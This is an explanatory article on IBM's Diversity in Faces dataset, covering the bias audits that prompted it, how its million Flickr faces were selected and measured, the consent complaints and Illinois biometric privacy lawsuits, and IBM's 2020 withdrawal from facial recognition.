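# IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset and its 2020 exit from facial recognition

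## How IBM built the Diversity in Faces dataset, 2018 to January 2019

In January 2019 IBM Research released Diversity in Faces (DiF), a dataset of measurements of about a million faces in photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. IBM meant it to help researchers make face recognition fairer. The company had not asked the people in the photographs for permission, and complaints and lawsuits followed. In June 2020 IBM told the US Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition.

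Facial recognition software compares face images to establish who someone is. It can compare one image with one other (verification), as when a phone checks its owner's face, or with many (identification), as when police search a photo database for a suspect. Facial analysis software estimates traits such as age or gender from a face without identifying the person. Both now rely on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. If a certain kind of face is rare in the training data, the program tends to make more mistakes on such faces. Developers count mistakes on a separate set of images, called the benchmark, and if it has the same gaps as the training data, the overall score can still look excellent.

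### The Gender Shades audit

The project followed an audit in which one of IBM's products did badly. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph: Microsoft's, Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii, and IBM's Watson Visual Recognition. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing benchmark and 86.2% of another, so they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the share of women in their parliaments and for populations at opposite ends of the skin-colour range. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge how skin reacts to sun. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

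In the tests, run in April and May 2017, IBM's service had an overall error rate of 12.1%, but the rate ranged from 0.3% for lighter-skinned men to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. It was 7.1% for lighter-skinned women and 12.0% for darker-skinned men. Microsoft's service and Face++ also did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% and 34.5%.

Differences in image quality are unlikely to explain most of the gap in IBM's error rates. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the range of skin types was wide. IBM's error rate there was 33.1% for darker-skinned women, against 1.6% for lighter-skinned men. This comparison did not show which aspects of the faces caused the errors, but Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with face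 shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested the role of hair, because most of the misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. If skin colour is only part of the cause, balancing a training set by skin colour alone may not fix the problem, and IBM later built its dataset around a similar idea.

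IBM sent the auditors a long written reply. According to Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial recognition software frequently thinks you're a man*, the company had spent nine months on a new version with different training data, and its own test on a similar set of faces found an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the original test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, with IBM improving the least. IBM's service still got 16.97% of darker-skinned women wrong, nearly five times the figure in its reply. Much of the difference is probably because IBM included only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer.

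Commercial services kept improving on this benchmark. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports much higher accuracy on darker-skinned women for Amazon and Microsoft than the 2018 audit had found, though an open-source classifier trained for the experiment still showed a gap as large as the old one. All of these tests concern facial analysis. The main evidence on facial recognition proper came in 2019 from the US standards agency NIST. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), NIST's tests found differences of orders of magnitude between demographic groups in false positives, where software matches two different people as the same person.

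### From the 2018 plan to the 2019 release

IBM thought the data were at fault. In June 2018, it announced that it would publish two collections of face images that autumn (Mojsilovic and Smith, *IBM to release world's largest facial analytics dataset*, 2018). One was a training set of over a million images, labelled by attributes (such as hair colour) and by identity, so that developers could tell which pictures showed the same person. IBM would use the location tags on Flickr photos to balance this set across countries. The other was a set of 36,000 faces, spread equally over ethnicities, genders and ages, for testing finished systems.

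The January release differed from the plan announced in June. DiF has no identity labels, and IBM did not use location tags to choose the photos. It is a set of measurements mainly for studying how varied a collection of faces is, and only secondarily for training a recognition system. Another version of the June announcement, carried by IT-Online, already described the project as an annotation dataset for studying bias, so the plan may have been changing even then. IBM's motive was later disputed too. According to Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets*, IBM said that DiF was for academic use and not for improving its products, while NBC said that IBM had presented it at the release as a response to Buolamwini's research. The two accounts are compatible, since an audit of a product can prompt research that is never used in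 the product.

*Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), the paper that describes the dataset, begins with the flaws of older collections. The best known, Labeled Faces in the Wild, holds 13,233 photos of 5,749 people, mostly celebrities and public figures. Its faces are 77.4% male and 81.2% lighter-skinned, and recognition systems had reached 99.8% accuracy on it. Of the eight datasets the four IBM researchers compared, six had more men than women and six were more than 80% lighter-skinned, with AgeDB the highest at 94.6%. The skin-tone figures are only roughly comparable because, as Merler and colleagues point out, each dataset's makers divided darker from lighter skin in their own way. Even the audit's own benchmark was unbalanced by age, since it was made up of members of parliament and so included no children.

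### Selecting a million faces

The photos came from YFCC-100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr items. Merler and colleagues describe the items as photos, while Route Fifty (2019) describes them as images and videos. Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released the collection in 2014 with material that users had uploaded over the previous ten years, according to a 2022 order from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, a later lawsuit over Diversity in Faces. David A. Shamma, who helped assemble the collection at Yahoo, told CBS News that computer vision academics had for years been scraping data wherever they could. YFCC-100M offered them an orderly alternative, and many of its photos carried a Creative Commons licence, a standard copyright permission from the photographer. Such a licence does not show whether the person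 in the picture consented, which became the centre of the complaints in 2019.

The selection went in this order:

1. IBM's software followed each link in YFCC-100M to see whether the Flickr page still existed, checked the licence, and downloaded the photo only if the licence was a Creative Commons one.
2. A neural network trained to detect faces marked every face in the photo.
3. DLIB, an open-source toolkit, located 68 key points on each face (along the jaw, brows, eyes, nose and lips) and estimated which way the head was turned.
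4. The software discarded faces smaller than 50 by 50 pixels, faces whose eyes were less than 30 pixels apart, and faces not looking more or less straight at the camera. Black-and-white and badly blurred photos also went.
5. It then rotated and scaled each remaining face so that the eyes sat at fixed positions, and saved a second, wider crop that kept some of the surroundings.

About 0.97 million faces remained. IBM chose them only for image quality and pose and did not try to balance age, gender or skin colour, so Merler and colleagues expect them to resemble the faces in YFCC-100M as a whole. However, Buolamwini and Gebru had warned that any systematic error in a face detector passes into a dataset collected with it. If the detector in the second step missed darker faces more often than lighter ones, those faces were lost before anyone measured them. Merler and colleagues do not report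 checking for this.

### The ten coding schemes

A facial coding scheme describes a face with a fixed set of measurements. Merler and colleagues picked ten schemes from fields such as anthropology, dermatology and psychology. They wanted schemes that other researchers had cited widely, that a computer could apply to a photo, and that a person could interpret, with continuous values where possible. Together the ten schemes produce 47 numbers for each face.

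| Group | Schemes | Numbers per face |
|---|---|---|
| Face shape | Craniofacial distances, areas and ratios | 8 + 12 + 8 |
| Surface | Symmetry; contrast; skin colour | 2 + 9 + 1 |
| Software's estimates | Age; gender | 1 + 1 |
| Human estimates | Age and gender | 2 |
| Image conditions | Pose and resolution | 3 |

The shape measurements come from the anthropologist Leslie Farkas, whose handbook defines 47 landmarks on the head and face (a different 47 from the total above). IBM derived 19 of them from the 68 key points. Two of the 19 had no matching key point, so IBM estimated them; for example, it placed the line between the lips at the average height of two lip points. IBM used the landmarks to calculate lengths, such as the height of the upper lip, and ratios, such as the nasal index, which is the width of the nose divided by its height. The scheme for "areas" actually consists of heights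 and widths.

To measure symmetry, the software compares the left half of the face with a mirror image of the right half, once by brightness and once by the direction of edges. Contrast is the difference in colour between the lips, eyes or eyebrows and the surrounding skin. Merler and colleagues included it because earlier research had found that people of several ethnic origins look younger when this contrast is high.

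Skin colour needed a method that did not require a dermatologist for a million faces. IBM used the individual typology angle, or ITA, which a computer can calculate from the colours of a pixel:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

L stands for lightness, on a scale from 0 to 100, and b for yellowness. A pixel with L = 65 and b = 15 gives arctan(1), which is 45 degrees. At L = 40 with the same yellowness, the result is arctan(−0.67), about −34 degrees. Higher angles mean lighter skin. The software takes readings from the forehead, cheeks and chin, smooths out stray values, and averages the most common value from each region into one score. Dermatologists take such readings with a device on the skin. IBM had only photographs, in which L also depends on the lighting. The formula doesn't correct for lighting, so the same face can get quite different angles in sun and in shade.

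IBM estimated age and gender by running every face through DEX, an existing neural network. DEX assigns a probability to each age from 0 to 100, and its age estimate is the average weighted by those probabilities. IBM also paid three people to label each face through the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight, and gave more weight to labels from people who had done better on test faces with known answers. The average age was 30.4 by the human labels and 26.3 by DEX.

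### Measuring diversity

To judge how varied the million faces were, Merler and colleagues borrowed from ecology, where researchers ask both how many species live in a place and how evenly the animals are spread among them. One of their measures is Simpson's D. Sort the faces into S classes, let p be the share of faces in each class, and

D = 1 / Σp², with evenness E = D / S.

If all faces fall into one class, D is 1. If they divide equally among S classes, D equals S and evenness is 1. With 20 equal classes, each share is 0.05, the squared shares add up to 0.05, and D is 20. The paper gives 2.563 for this example, which does not follow from its formula, but its results for the actual faces do fit the formula. The human age labels use seven groups, from 0–3 years to over 60, and have a D of 4.40, so the faces are about as varied in age as a collection divided equally among 4.4 groups. Evenness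 is 4.40 / 7, or 0.63, which shows that some age groups are much larger than others.

The shape measurements score far higher. Evenness is between 0.97 and 0.98 for all 28 of them, and Merler and colleagues conclude that they capture variation which age and gender miss. This is the weakest step in the analysis, because a length in pixels has no natural classes and the choice of bins can determine the result. Dividing D by evenness shows that each measurement had six bins, but the paper does not explain where their edges lay. If a measurement follows a bell curve and each bin is one standard deviation wide, about two thirds of the faces land in the middle two bins and evenness is near 0.6. If the edges are instead placed so that each bin holds a sixth of the faces, evenness is close to 1 for any collection, even a thousand portraits of near-identical men. Near-identical scores for 28 quite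 different measurements look more like the second case, though the paper does not provide enough information to be sure. The scores show that the faces fell almost evenly into six bins, but not whether the faces were unusually diverse.

For gender, DEX gives each face a score between 0 and 1, and the analysis again appears to use six bins. Merler and colleagues translate the spread of scores into 4.4 classes and suggest that this may reflect sub-classes of gender, but it could as easily reflect the software's confidence in its classifications.

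IBM's announcement, *IBM Research releases 'Diversity in Faces' dataset to advance study of fairness* (2019), went further than the paper by claiming that DiF had a more balanced distribution and broader coverage than earlier datasets. The paper's April 2019 revision leaves the same analysis of other datasets to future work, and its table of skin colour in existing collections omits DiF, so the claim had little published support.

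Merler and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They write that Flickr's users do not represent the world's population, so the dataset is "not completely balanced on its own." Its human gender labels allow only male and female, a scheme they call an over-simplification when discussing earlier datasets. DEX was trained on a narrow set of faces and is therefore "not likely to be fair", but they defend it as a first way to get a continuous measure of age, to be replaced as better data arrive.

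### Who could get the data

IBM released DiF only on request. A researcher had to fill in a questionnaire and email it to IBM, confirming that the use was for research and accepting the terms. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington later summarised those terms as allowing only non-commercial research and forbidding use of the dataset to identify anyone in the pictures. Michele Merler, the paper's first author, checked that a request had a legitimate research purpose and then emailed a link to a temporary online folder. The blogger Durusau objected at the time that these limits on access were unfair.

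The download contained links and measurements, but not the photos. The Register's *While Google agonizes over military AI, IBM is happy to pick up the slack* (2019) put its size at about 376 megabytes, or less than 400 bytes a face, enough for a web address and a row of numbers. Anyone who wanted the pictures had to fetch them from Flickr. The terms, as quoted in KnowTechie's *IBM uses Flickr selfies for training facial recognition systems*, made the recipient "solely responsible" for working out what further consents the images might need.

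IBM also asked recipients to delete the dataset after use, but The Register could not establish how the company would enforce any of these terms. In April 2019 the DiF team sent a new download link to hundreds of approved people in a single email that showed all their addresses. Most recipients were students and academics, but they also included staff of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, two employees of the US defence contractor MITRE, and a doctoral student at China's National University of Defense Technology.

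## Complaints about consent in 2019 and the lawsuits that followed

On 12 March 2019 the journalist Olivia Solon reported for NBC News that IBM had made Diversity in Faces from Flickr photos without asking the photographers or the people in them. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* points out that IBM named the Yahoo collection as its source when it launched the project, but the Flickr users whom NBC interviewed did not know that their pictures were in the dataset. According to KnowTechie, someone gave NBC a copy of the dataset, and NBC built an online tool where photographers could check for their photos.

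Greg Peverill-Conti, a public relations executive, had taken more than 700 of the photos in the dataset. He told NBC that none of the people in them knew about this use, and called it "a little sketchy" that IBM had told nobody, according to ITPro's *IBM used Flickr photos to train image recognition tech without user consent*. Caterina Fake, who co-founded Flickr, found 14 of her own photos and complained on Twitter that IBM had promised an opt-out but made it impossible to use. Jessamyn West, a community technologist with 15 photos in the dataset, told Axios that she worried less about her own picture than about "mission creep", in which people give permission for one thing and see it turn into another. Some photographers, however, told NBC they were happy for their work to make the software more accurate, according to Biometric Update.

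IBM replied that it took privacy very seriously. It said that it had limited the dataset to annotations of publicly available images, that only verified researchers could get it, and that "individuals can opt-out". The campaign group Privacy International told BBC News (*IBM used Flickr photos for facial-recognition project*) that IBM should have obtained consent directly from the people pictured, and that IBM had broken Flickr's community rule, "Don't be creepy."

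### Why opting out barely worked

To have a photo removed, a photographer or a person in the picture had to email IBM a link to it. *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (Price, 2019) points out that IBM had not published the photographers' user names, so people could not find out from the company which links to send.

NBC's tool let photographers check whether their pictures were in the dataset, but it searched by the photographer's user name, so someone who appeared in another person's photo had to know who had taken it. Tim Janecyk, who later sued IBM, photographed strangers on the streets of Chicago, and 24 of his pictures were in the dataset. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, he did not know the names of most of the people in them. Those people would have had little reason to search for his user name.

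Even photographers who knew what to ask for could fail to get their photos removed. One asked IBM to remove more than 1,000 photos and IBM deleted four, according to Futurism's *The Face Images Used to Train AI Are Taken Without Consent*. Removal also did not affect copies that researchers already had. Raicu notes in *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses* that about 250 organisations had asked for access by then. IBM could have offered a search tool like NBC's without releasing any face measurements, which would have fixed the problem with removal requests but not the problem of existing copies.

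IBM kept distributing the dataset after the complaints and was still sending out download links in April 2019. Raicu found that by January 2020 the apparent download link on IBM's website led instead to a general page called "Trusting AI". IBM therefore seems to have stopped offering the dataset publicly between those dates, apparently without announcing it. Despite IBM's request for deletion, at least one copy remained after the project it was meant for had ended, and Microsoft later found it on a research server in New York.

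### What the licences covered

NBC wrote in its headline that IBM had "scraped" the photos, and David Harlow, a health care lawyer, objected to the word. Harlow (2019), in *IBM's Facial Recognition Database*, argued that the photos "were licensed" because each photographer had chosen a Creative Commons licence. Both descriptions are accurate, since scraping usually means collecting automatically, whether or not the photos are licensed.

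Creative Commons, the organisation that writes the licences, issued a statement titled *Use and Fair Use* the day after the NBC report. It said that IBM might not have needed a licence, since US copyright law permits some copying without permission as fair use, but that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy or settling research ethics. Harlow made a similar concession with an example from about 2007, when a phone company used a Creative Commons photo in an advertisement and the person in it sued. A US court dismissed the case because the company was foreign, but Harlow thought the claim might otherwise have succeeded, because the photographer "could waive his rights but not hers."

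The defenders and the critics agreed that the licence settled only the photographer's copyright. They disagreed about whether the person pictured still had any right to assert. Harlow doubted it. He argued that nobody needs consent to photograph people in public places, that research is not advertising, and that an ordinary privacy claim would require proof of damage. He was less sure about the ethics, because people who shared photos ten years earlier could hardly have had this use in mind. The photos' tags support that doubt. Harvey (2021) examined a sample of the data in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a page of the research project Exposing.ai, and found "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" among the ten most common tags. Because IBM took only Creative Commons photos, the people who shared most freely were the most likely to end up in the dataset.

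Harvey also complains on behalf of the photographers that IBM gave them no credit, though many of the licences require it. He suggests that this could amount to hundreds of thousands of violations. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because Creative Commons requires attribution when someone distributes a licensed work as part of a dataset, and IBM had not distributed the photos themselves. The guidance also accepts, in some cases, a link to a page that names the photographer. Harvey responds that IBM gave no credit in a form a person could read. Nobody had brought this claim to court when he wrote.

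IBM's best defence was that the project aimed to make facial recognition fairer, but Woodrow Hartzog, a professor of law and computer science at Northeastern University, did not think this answered the criticism. He told NBC, in a remark reprinted in Stanford CIS's *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'*, that the technology is "incredibly harmful when it's inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets." Inaccurate software can lead police to the wrong person, and accurate software makes it easier to follow anyone. If Hartzog is right, consent matters even when the research is well meant, because a person may reasonably refuse to help improve a surveillance tool. Brian Brackeen, who founded the facial recognition company Kairos, told NBC that companies often build commercial products on academic research that used people's faces without permission, a practice he called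 "money laundering".

### The Illinois law and the September 2020 ruling

Illinois had passed a law in 2008 recognising the rights that the critics had in mind, though Harlow had written that he knew of no such law. The Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company to explain its purpose and get written consent before it collects a person's "biometric identifiers", which include fingerprints and scans of face geometry. It also restricts disclosure and bans companies from selling or otherwise profiting from the data. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, without having to prove a larger loss.

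Steven Vance, an Illinois resident, sued IBM on 24 January 2020. In *Class Action Complaint*, Vance (2020) says that the dataset contained 61 of his photos, including one he had uploaded in 2008 of himself and two relatives. He wanted to represent every Illinois resident whose face IBM had measured, and asked the court to make IBM delete the data and recover the copies it had given out. Janecyk soon joined him. During 2020 the two men also sued Microsoft, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst, a company that sells facial recognition to police. No court found in any of the five cases that making or using the dataset had broken the law.

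The complaint estimated that the dataset included more than 10,000 Illinois residents. One intentional violation for each would mean more than $50 million in damages, and the complaint alleged several violations per person. The estimate of residents is plausible but probably high. The complaint cites research that over 30% of Flickr images come from the United States, and about 4% of Americans live in Illinois, so a million faces would include some 12,000 from the state. However, some people appear in the dataset more than once, so the number of residents would be lower.

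IBM asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. IBM's main argument was that BIPA excludes photographs from its definition of biometric identifiers, and that the exclusion must also cover information taken from photographs.

On 15 September, Kocoras (2020) rejected IBM's argument in *Vance v. IBM* that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act did not cover face measurements taken from photographs. The judge followed an earlier decision about Google, which had used customers' photos to compute "face templates", sets of measurements that software can compare. Because the Act does not state how a company must scan a face, measurements extracted from a photograph can be an identifier, even though the photograph itself is not. On IBM's reading, a company could have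 avoided the law by photographing people first and measuring the pictures afterwards.

Google used its templates to identify people, whereas Merler later stated that IBM's measurements were "never intended to identify any particular individual." At that stage of the case, Kocoras had to accept the allegation that they could be used to do so. Neither his ruling nor the later judgments decided whether IBM's 47 numbers can pick out one person in a million. Identification could have been possible even without the measurements, since each link led back to the Flickr account that had posted the photo.

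Five of the seven claims survived:

- collecting biometric data without written consent
- selling or profiting from it
- disclosing it
- failing to protect it
- unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense

Kocoras dismissed the claim that IBM had no public schedule for deleting the data. An appeals court had decided that publishing a schedule is a duty companies owe to the public at large, so an individual could not sue over it in federal court. He also dismissed the separate claim for an injunction, because an injunction is a remedy rather than a legal claim.

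IBM had also argued that BIPA does not apply outside Illinois. Both sides accepted this as a general rule but disagreed about where the relevant events had happened. Kocoras wanted evidence on where IBM had made its scans before he decided. The same issue was decisive in the cases against Microsoft and Amazon.

### Microsoft and Amazon, October 2022

Judge James L. Robart in Seattle presided over both cases and ruled for the companies on 17 October 2022. He granted summary judgment, which means he found from the evidence that there was nothing for a trial to decide. According to the decision in the Microsoft case, two people connected with the company had downloaded the dataset in February 2019.

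Benjamin Skrainka, a contractor, was designing a test for facial recognition software that Microsoft was thinking of acquiring. He looked through some of the photos, ran Microsoft's software on faces from them, and decided the photos were too poor in quality and too unlike passport pictures to be useful. Samira Samadi, a doctoral student on an internship, wanted to study how people make decisions with the help of facial recognition. She gave up after about half an hour because she needed several photos of each person, which the dataset did not offer. Neither was interested in IBM's measurements. Skrainka's project is difficult to reconcile with IBM's non-commercial terms, yet IBM had approved his request, so its checks on access were evidently not very strict.

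Under Illinois law, the events behind the claim had to have occurred "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Vance and Janecyk said that they lived, uploaded their photos and suffered the harm there, and that Microsoft might have stored encrypted fragments of the file in a Chicago data centre. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington found this insufficient because Skrainka had downloaded the file in Washington State and Samadi in New York, and the part of BIPA at issue covers obtaining data, not storing it afterwards. The court contrasted the case with earlier ones against Facebook and the photo service Shutterfly, where the company itself had scanned pictures that its Illinois customers uploaded. In this case, Flickr, Yahoo and IBM had done the collecting and scanning.

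This reasoning leaves a gap in the law's protection. The people in the photos had a weaker case because Microsoft had obtained their data through other companies and so had no dealings with them.

The unjust enrichment claim failed for lack of evidence that Microsoft had gained anything from the data. Amazon won on the same two grounds. Its staff had worked with the dataset in Washington and Georgia, according to *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits*, by Perkins Coie, the law firm that defended Google. Researchers said they rejected the data partly because the photos were not demographically balanced, a weakness IBM had admitted in its own paper.

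Robart decided the BIPA claims on where the events took place, so he did not rule on the companies' other defences, including the argument that the law cannot require consent from people whom the recipient of a dataset cannot identify. In 2021, he had already dismissed a claim that Microsoft profited from biometric data by using it to improve its products. He reasoned that if this counted as profiting, BIPA would forbid the sale of any product with biometric features, since developers need biometric data to build them. He let a similar claim against Amazon continue for a time because Vance and Janecyk alleged that the company's Rekognition service gave police access to the faces themselves.

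### How the IBM case ended

The case against IBM never reached that stage. On 11 May 2023 Vance and Janecyk dropped it "with prejudice", meaning they cannot bring it again, according to a brief that Google (2024) filed in its own defence. They also dropped the FaceFirst case with prejudice that October. The legal blog Inside Privacy describes both cases as ending by agreement, but the terms do not appear to be public.

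IBM would have had a good argument that its work took place outside Illinois. Merler had stated that the whole team worked in Yorktown Heights and stored the data in Poughkeepsie, both in New York. But IBM had scanned the photos itself, so it could not blame another company for that step as Microsoft had. A trial might have tested whether the Illinois law covers scanning photos from Illinois on a computer in New York.

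### Google, 2024 to 2025

The Google case was on hold from February 2021 until August 2023, pending the outcome of the IBM case. On 15 March 2024, Judge Beth Labson Freeman, in California, dismissed the complaint. MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Google In Battle Over Faceprint Database* quotes her as writing that it lacked "any indication that Google did anything in Illinois."

Inside Privacy calls this ruling summary judgment, but Google's brief and Biometric Update's *Google's BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons* identify it as a dismissal under Rule 12(b)(6), which applies to complaints that fail to state a valid legal claim. Google had good reason to describe the ruling accurately, since it was writing to the judge who had made it. Summary judgment also would not fit the case, because Freeman had not examined evidence about Google's conduct and she allowed Vance and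 Janecyk to try again.

In their amended complaint, filed in April 2024, the plaintiffs alleged that Google had offices in Chicago, that engineers there worked on its Pixel phones, and that Google had obtained the dataset to make the phones fairer and more accurate. Google replied that none of the articles cited in the complaint connected the dataset with the Pixel or Chicago. But at a hearing that October, Freeman told Google's lawyers, "I fear that the case will go forward," according to Courthouse News' *After setbacks, Google privacy suit moves forward*. She said she could not yet interpret the evidence in Google's favour, but that the case would be over if it turned out that nothing important had happened in Illinois.

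In December 2024 she dismissed only part of the amended complaint. Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reported in October 2025 that the two sides had reached a settlement on undisclosed terms and had 60 days to carry it out. They settled before the court ruled on whether Google had used the dataset in Illinois, or at all.

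## IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition in June 2020

In June 2020, less than five months after Vance sued IBM, the company told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose face software. IBM had been cutting back its face products since 2018, though the announcement looked sudden. In autumn 2019, it had argued against bans on the technology.

### Products and policy before the letter

One of IBM's face products was a function of Watson Visual Recognition, the cloud service that had done badly in *Gender Shades*. A customer sent in a photo, and the service returned the position of each face with an estimated age range and gender, and a confidence score for each estimate. It could also return a person's name until 2 April 2018, when IBM removed the names and left only facial analysis. IBM stated in its developer documentation that the function did "not support general biometric facial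 recognition".

IBM also made software for searching surveillance video. The New York police secretly gave the company footage of thousands of people, according to Type Investigations' *IBM used NYPD surveillance footage to develop technology* (2018), a joint investigation with The Intercept. From as early as 2012, IBM used the footage to develop searches by hair colour, facial hair and skin tone. It came from fewer than 50 of the force's 512 public cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Police camera footage quietly used in IBM video search feature development*.

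The police replied that only a few counterterrorism staff had evaluated these features and that the force had then declined them. Privacy International's *US police secretly trial IBM software that includes skin tone search functions* reports that the force phased out IBM's software in 2016. Campus police at California State University, Northridge, however, used the software and found it helpful in investigations. These searches did not identify anyone, so they were not strictly facial recognition, but searching a crowd by skin tone is an obvious way to carry out racial profiling.

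IBM had also sold video analytics to Davao City in the Philippines, where the authorities used it in drug enforcement. Human Rights Watch had earlier found evidence that law enforcement there appeared complicit in death squads that targeted alleged drug dealers. IBM declined to say whether it had looked into human rights before the sale. Type Investigations' *IBM withdraws video analytics surveillance product following media scrutiny* (2019) reported in July 2019, eleven months before the letter to Congress, that the company had taken a video analytics product off the market.

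IBM set out its policy on the technology that November in IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, by its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, and Ryan Hagemann of its Policy Lab. They opposed "blanket bans" and proposed rules for particular uses and users, strictest where the possible harm was greatest. In their view it made no sense to regulate a smartphone in the same way as a police body camera. They asked for three main things:

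- consent before an organisation uses facial recognition to authenticate someone
- export controls, especially on software that searches a database for a match
- regular public reports on police use, with people checking the results at suitable points in an investigation

Mass surveillance and racial profiling were to be off-limits everywhere.

The proposal also suited IBM commercially. San Francisco had banned city agencies from using facial recognition, and other places were considering restrictions. Axios' *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans* (2019) pointed out that IBM was joining Microsoft, Amazon and the US Chamber of Commerce in asking for federal rules, and that these companies stood to gain if the market stayed open.

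The paper's position on consent is hard to reconcile with Diversity in Faces. Montgomery and Hagemann wrote that social media platforms should get users' express consent before scanning uploaded photos for their faces, because people deserve to know how their image will be used and to have a chance to avoid it. IBM had not asked anyone for consent when it released the dataset ten months earlier. The proposed rule covered platforms but not companies that collect photos from them, so IBM would not have broken it, but the reason given for the rule applies equally to both.

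### The letter of 8 June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Two weeks later Arvind Krishna, who had become IBM's chief executive in April, wrote to Senators Cory Booker and Kamala Harris and Representatives Karen Bass, Hakeem Jeffries and Jerrold Nadler. Route Fifty's *IBM bows out of facial recognition market* (2020) notes that all five were Democrats who had just sponsored a police reform bill, the Justice in Policing Act.

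Only one paragraph of the letter, in the part on technology, is about facial recognition. Bernoff's *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter with a commentary. On police reform, Krishna asked Congress to bring more misconduct cases into federal court, set up a federal register of misconduct, and change qualified immunity, the doctrine that often prevents people from suing officers who violate their rights. He also promoted P-TECH, a school programme developed by IBM that combines high school with a two-year college degree, and asked for federal student grants to cover more kinds of job training.

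That paragraph opens with the sentence that made the news: "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." Krishna was describing something IBM had already done, and he made no promise about the future. He did not name a product or define "general purpose". If he meant a ready-made product sold for any use, IBM could still build a face recognition system for a single client without contradicting him. That possibility became important in disputes over IBM's later contracts.

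Krishna also wrote that IBM "firmly opposes and will not condone" the use of any technology, including other companies' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic rights, or purposes contrary to IBM's values. IBM had condemned mass surveillance and racial profiling in similar terms seven months earlier. The mention of other companies' products was new, but refusing to condone a use is weaker than refusing to supply a customer. Biometric Update's *IBM pulls face biometrics and questions their use by law enforcement* took the sentence as a pledge not to support such uses, but even then IBM would decide for itself what counted as mass surveillance.

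Krishna's call for a national dialogue on "whether and how" domestic police should use facial recognition was a larger change. In 2019 IBM had asked for reports and human checks, which assumed police would keep using the software. By adding "whether", Krishna accepted that they might have to stop. However, he did not ask Congress to stop them, and by specifying "domestic" police he left out foreign forces such as Davao City's.

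In his last request, which concerned AI in general, Krishna wrote that sellers and users share a responsibility to test AI for bias, particularly in law enforcement, and to have the tests audited and reported. Audits of this kind had exposed the error rates of IBM's own software in 2018. But testing for bias only makes sense for tools that the police are going to use, and in the next paragraph Krishna recommended body cameras and "modern data analytics techniques". Testing would also not address Hartzog's objection that facial recognition is more oppressive when it is accurate.

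In his letter, Krishna objected to biased software and to what the police might do with it, whereas the complaints of 2019 had been about how IBM got the faces. He did not mention Diversity in Faces, the Illinois lawsuit, Watson Visual Recognition, consent or privacy. The letter did not commit IBM to delete the dataset or to ask people before using their photos in future research.

### What IBM told reporters

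IBM made its broadest commitments in statements to the press. It told The Verge that it would also stop developing and researching the technology (Peters, 2020, *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*). A company representative told Axios that IBM would "no longer market, sell or update these products" but would support existing clients as needed. The representative added that IBM had made the decisions over several months and had already informed its customers (Axios, 2020, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*).

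These statements went well beyond the letter, since a promise to end research would also rule out another project like Diversity in Faces. They were also less formal, and it is unclear whether "the technology" meant all facial recognition or only the general-purpose kind. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* quotes a tweet by Christopher Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, that announced "a sunset of facial recognition products" without limiting it to general-purpose ones. Biometric Update reported more cautiously that IBM was "mostly exiting" the business.

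### What IBM withdrew, and when

IBM's technical records do not support the common account that the letter shut down Watson Visual Recognition. The dates below come from IBM's documentation, a change log for one of its developer kits (IBM (2024)), and Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks software releases. A developer kit is a library that programmers use to connect their own software to a service, and an instance is one customer's copy of the service.

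| Date | Change to Watson Visual Recognition |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2018 | The face function stops returning names |
| 17 January 2019 | IBM adds a language setting to the face function |
| 23 April 2020 | IBM releases version 8.4.0 of its Java kit, which has no face function |
| 3 June 2020 | IBM adds a function for downloading model files |
| 8 June 2020 | Krishna's letter |
| 27 August 2020 | IBM is still updating the service |
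| 7 January 2021 | Customers can no longer create instances |
| 1 December 2021 | Support ends, and IBM is due to delete all remaining instances |
| 21 March 2022 | IBM removes the service from the Java kit |

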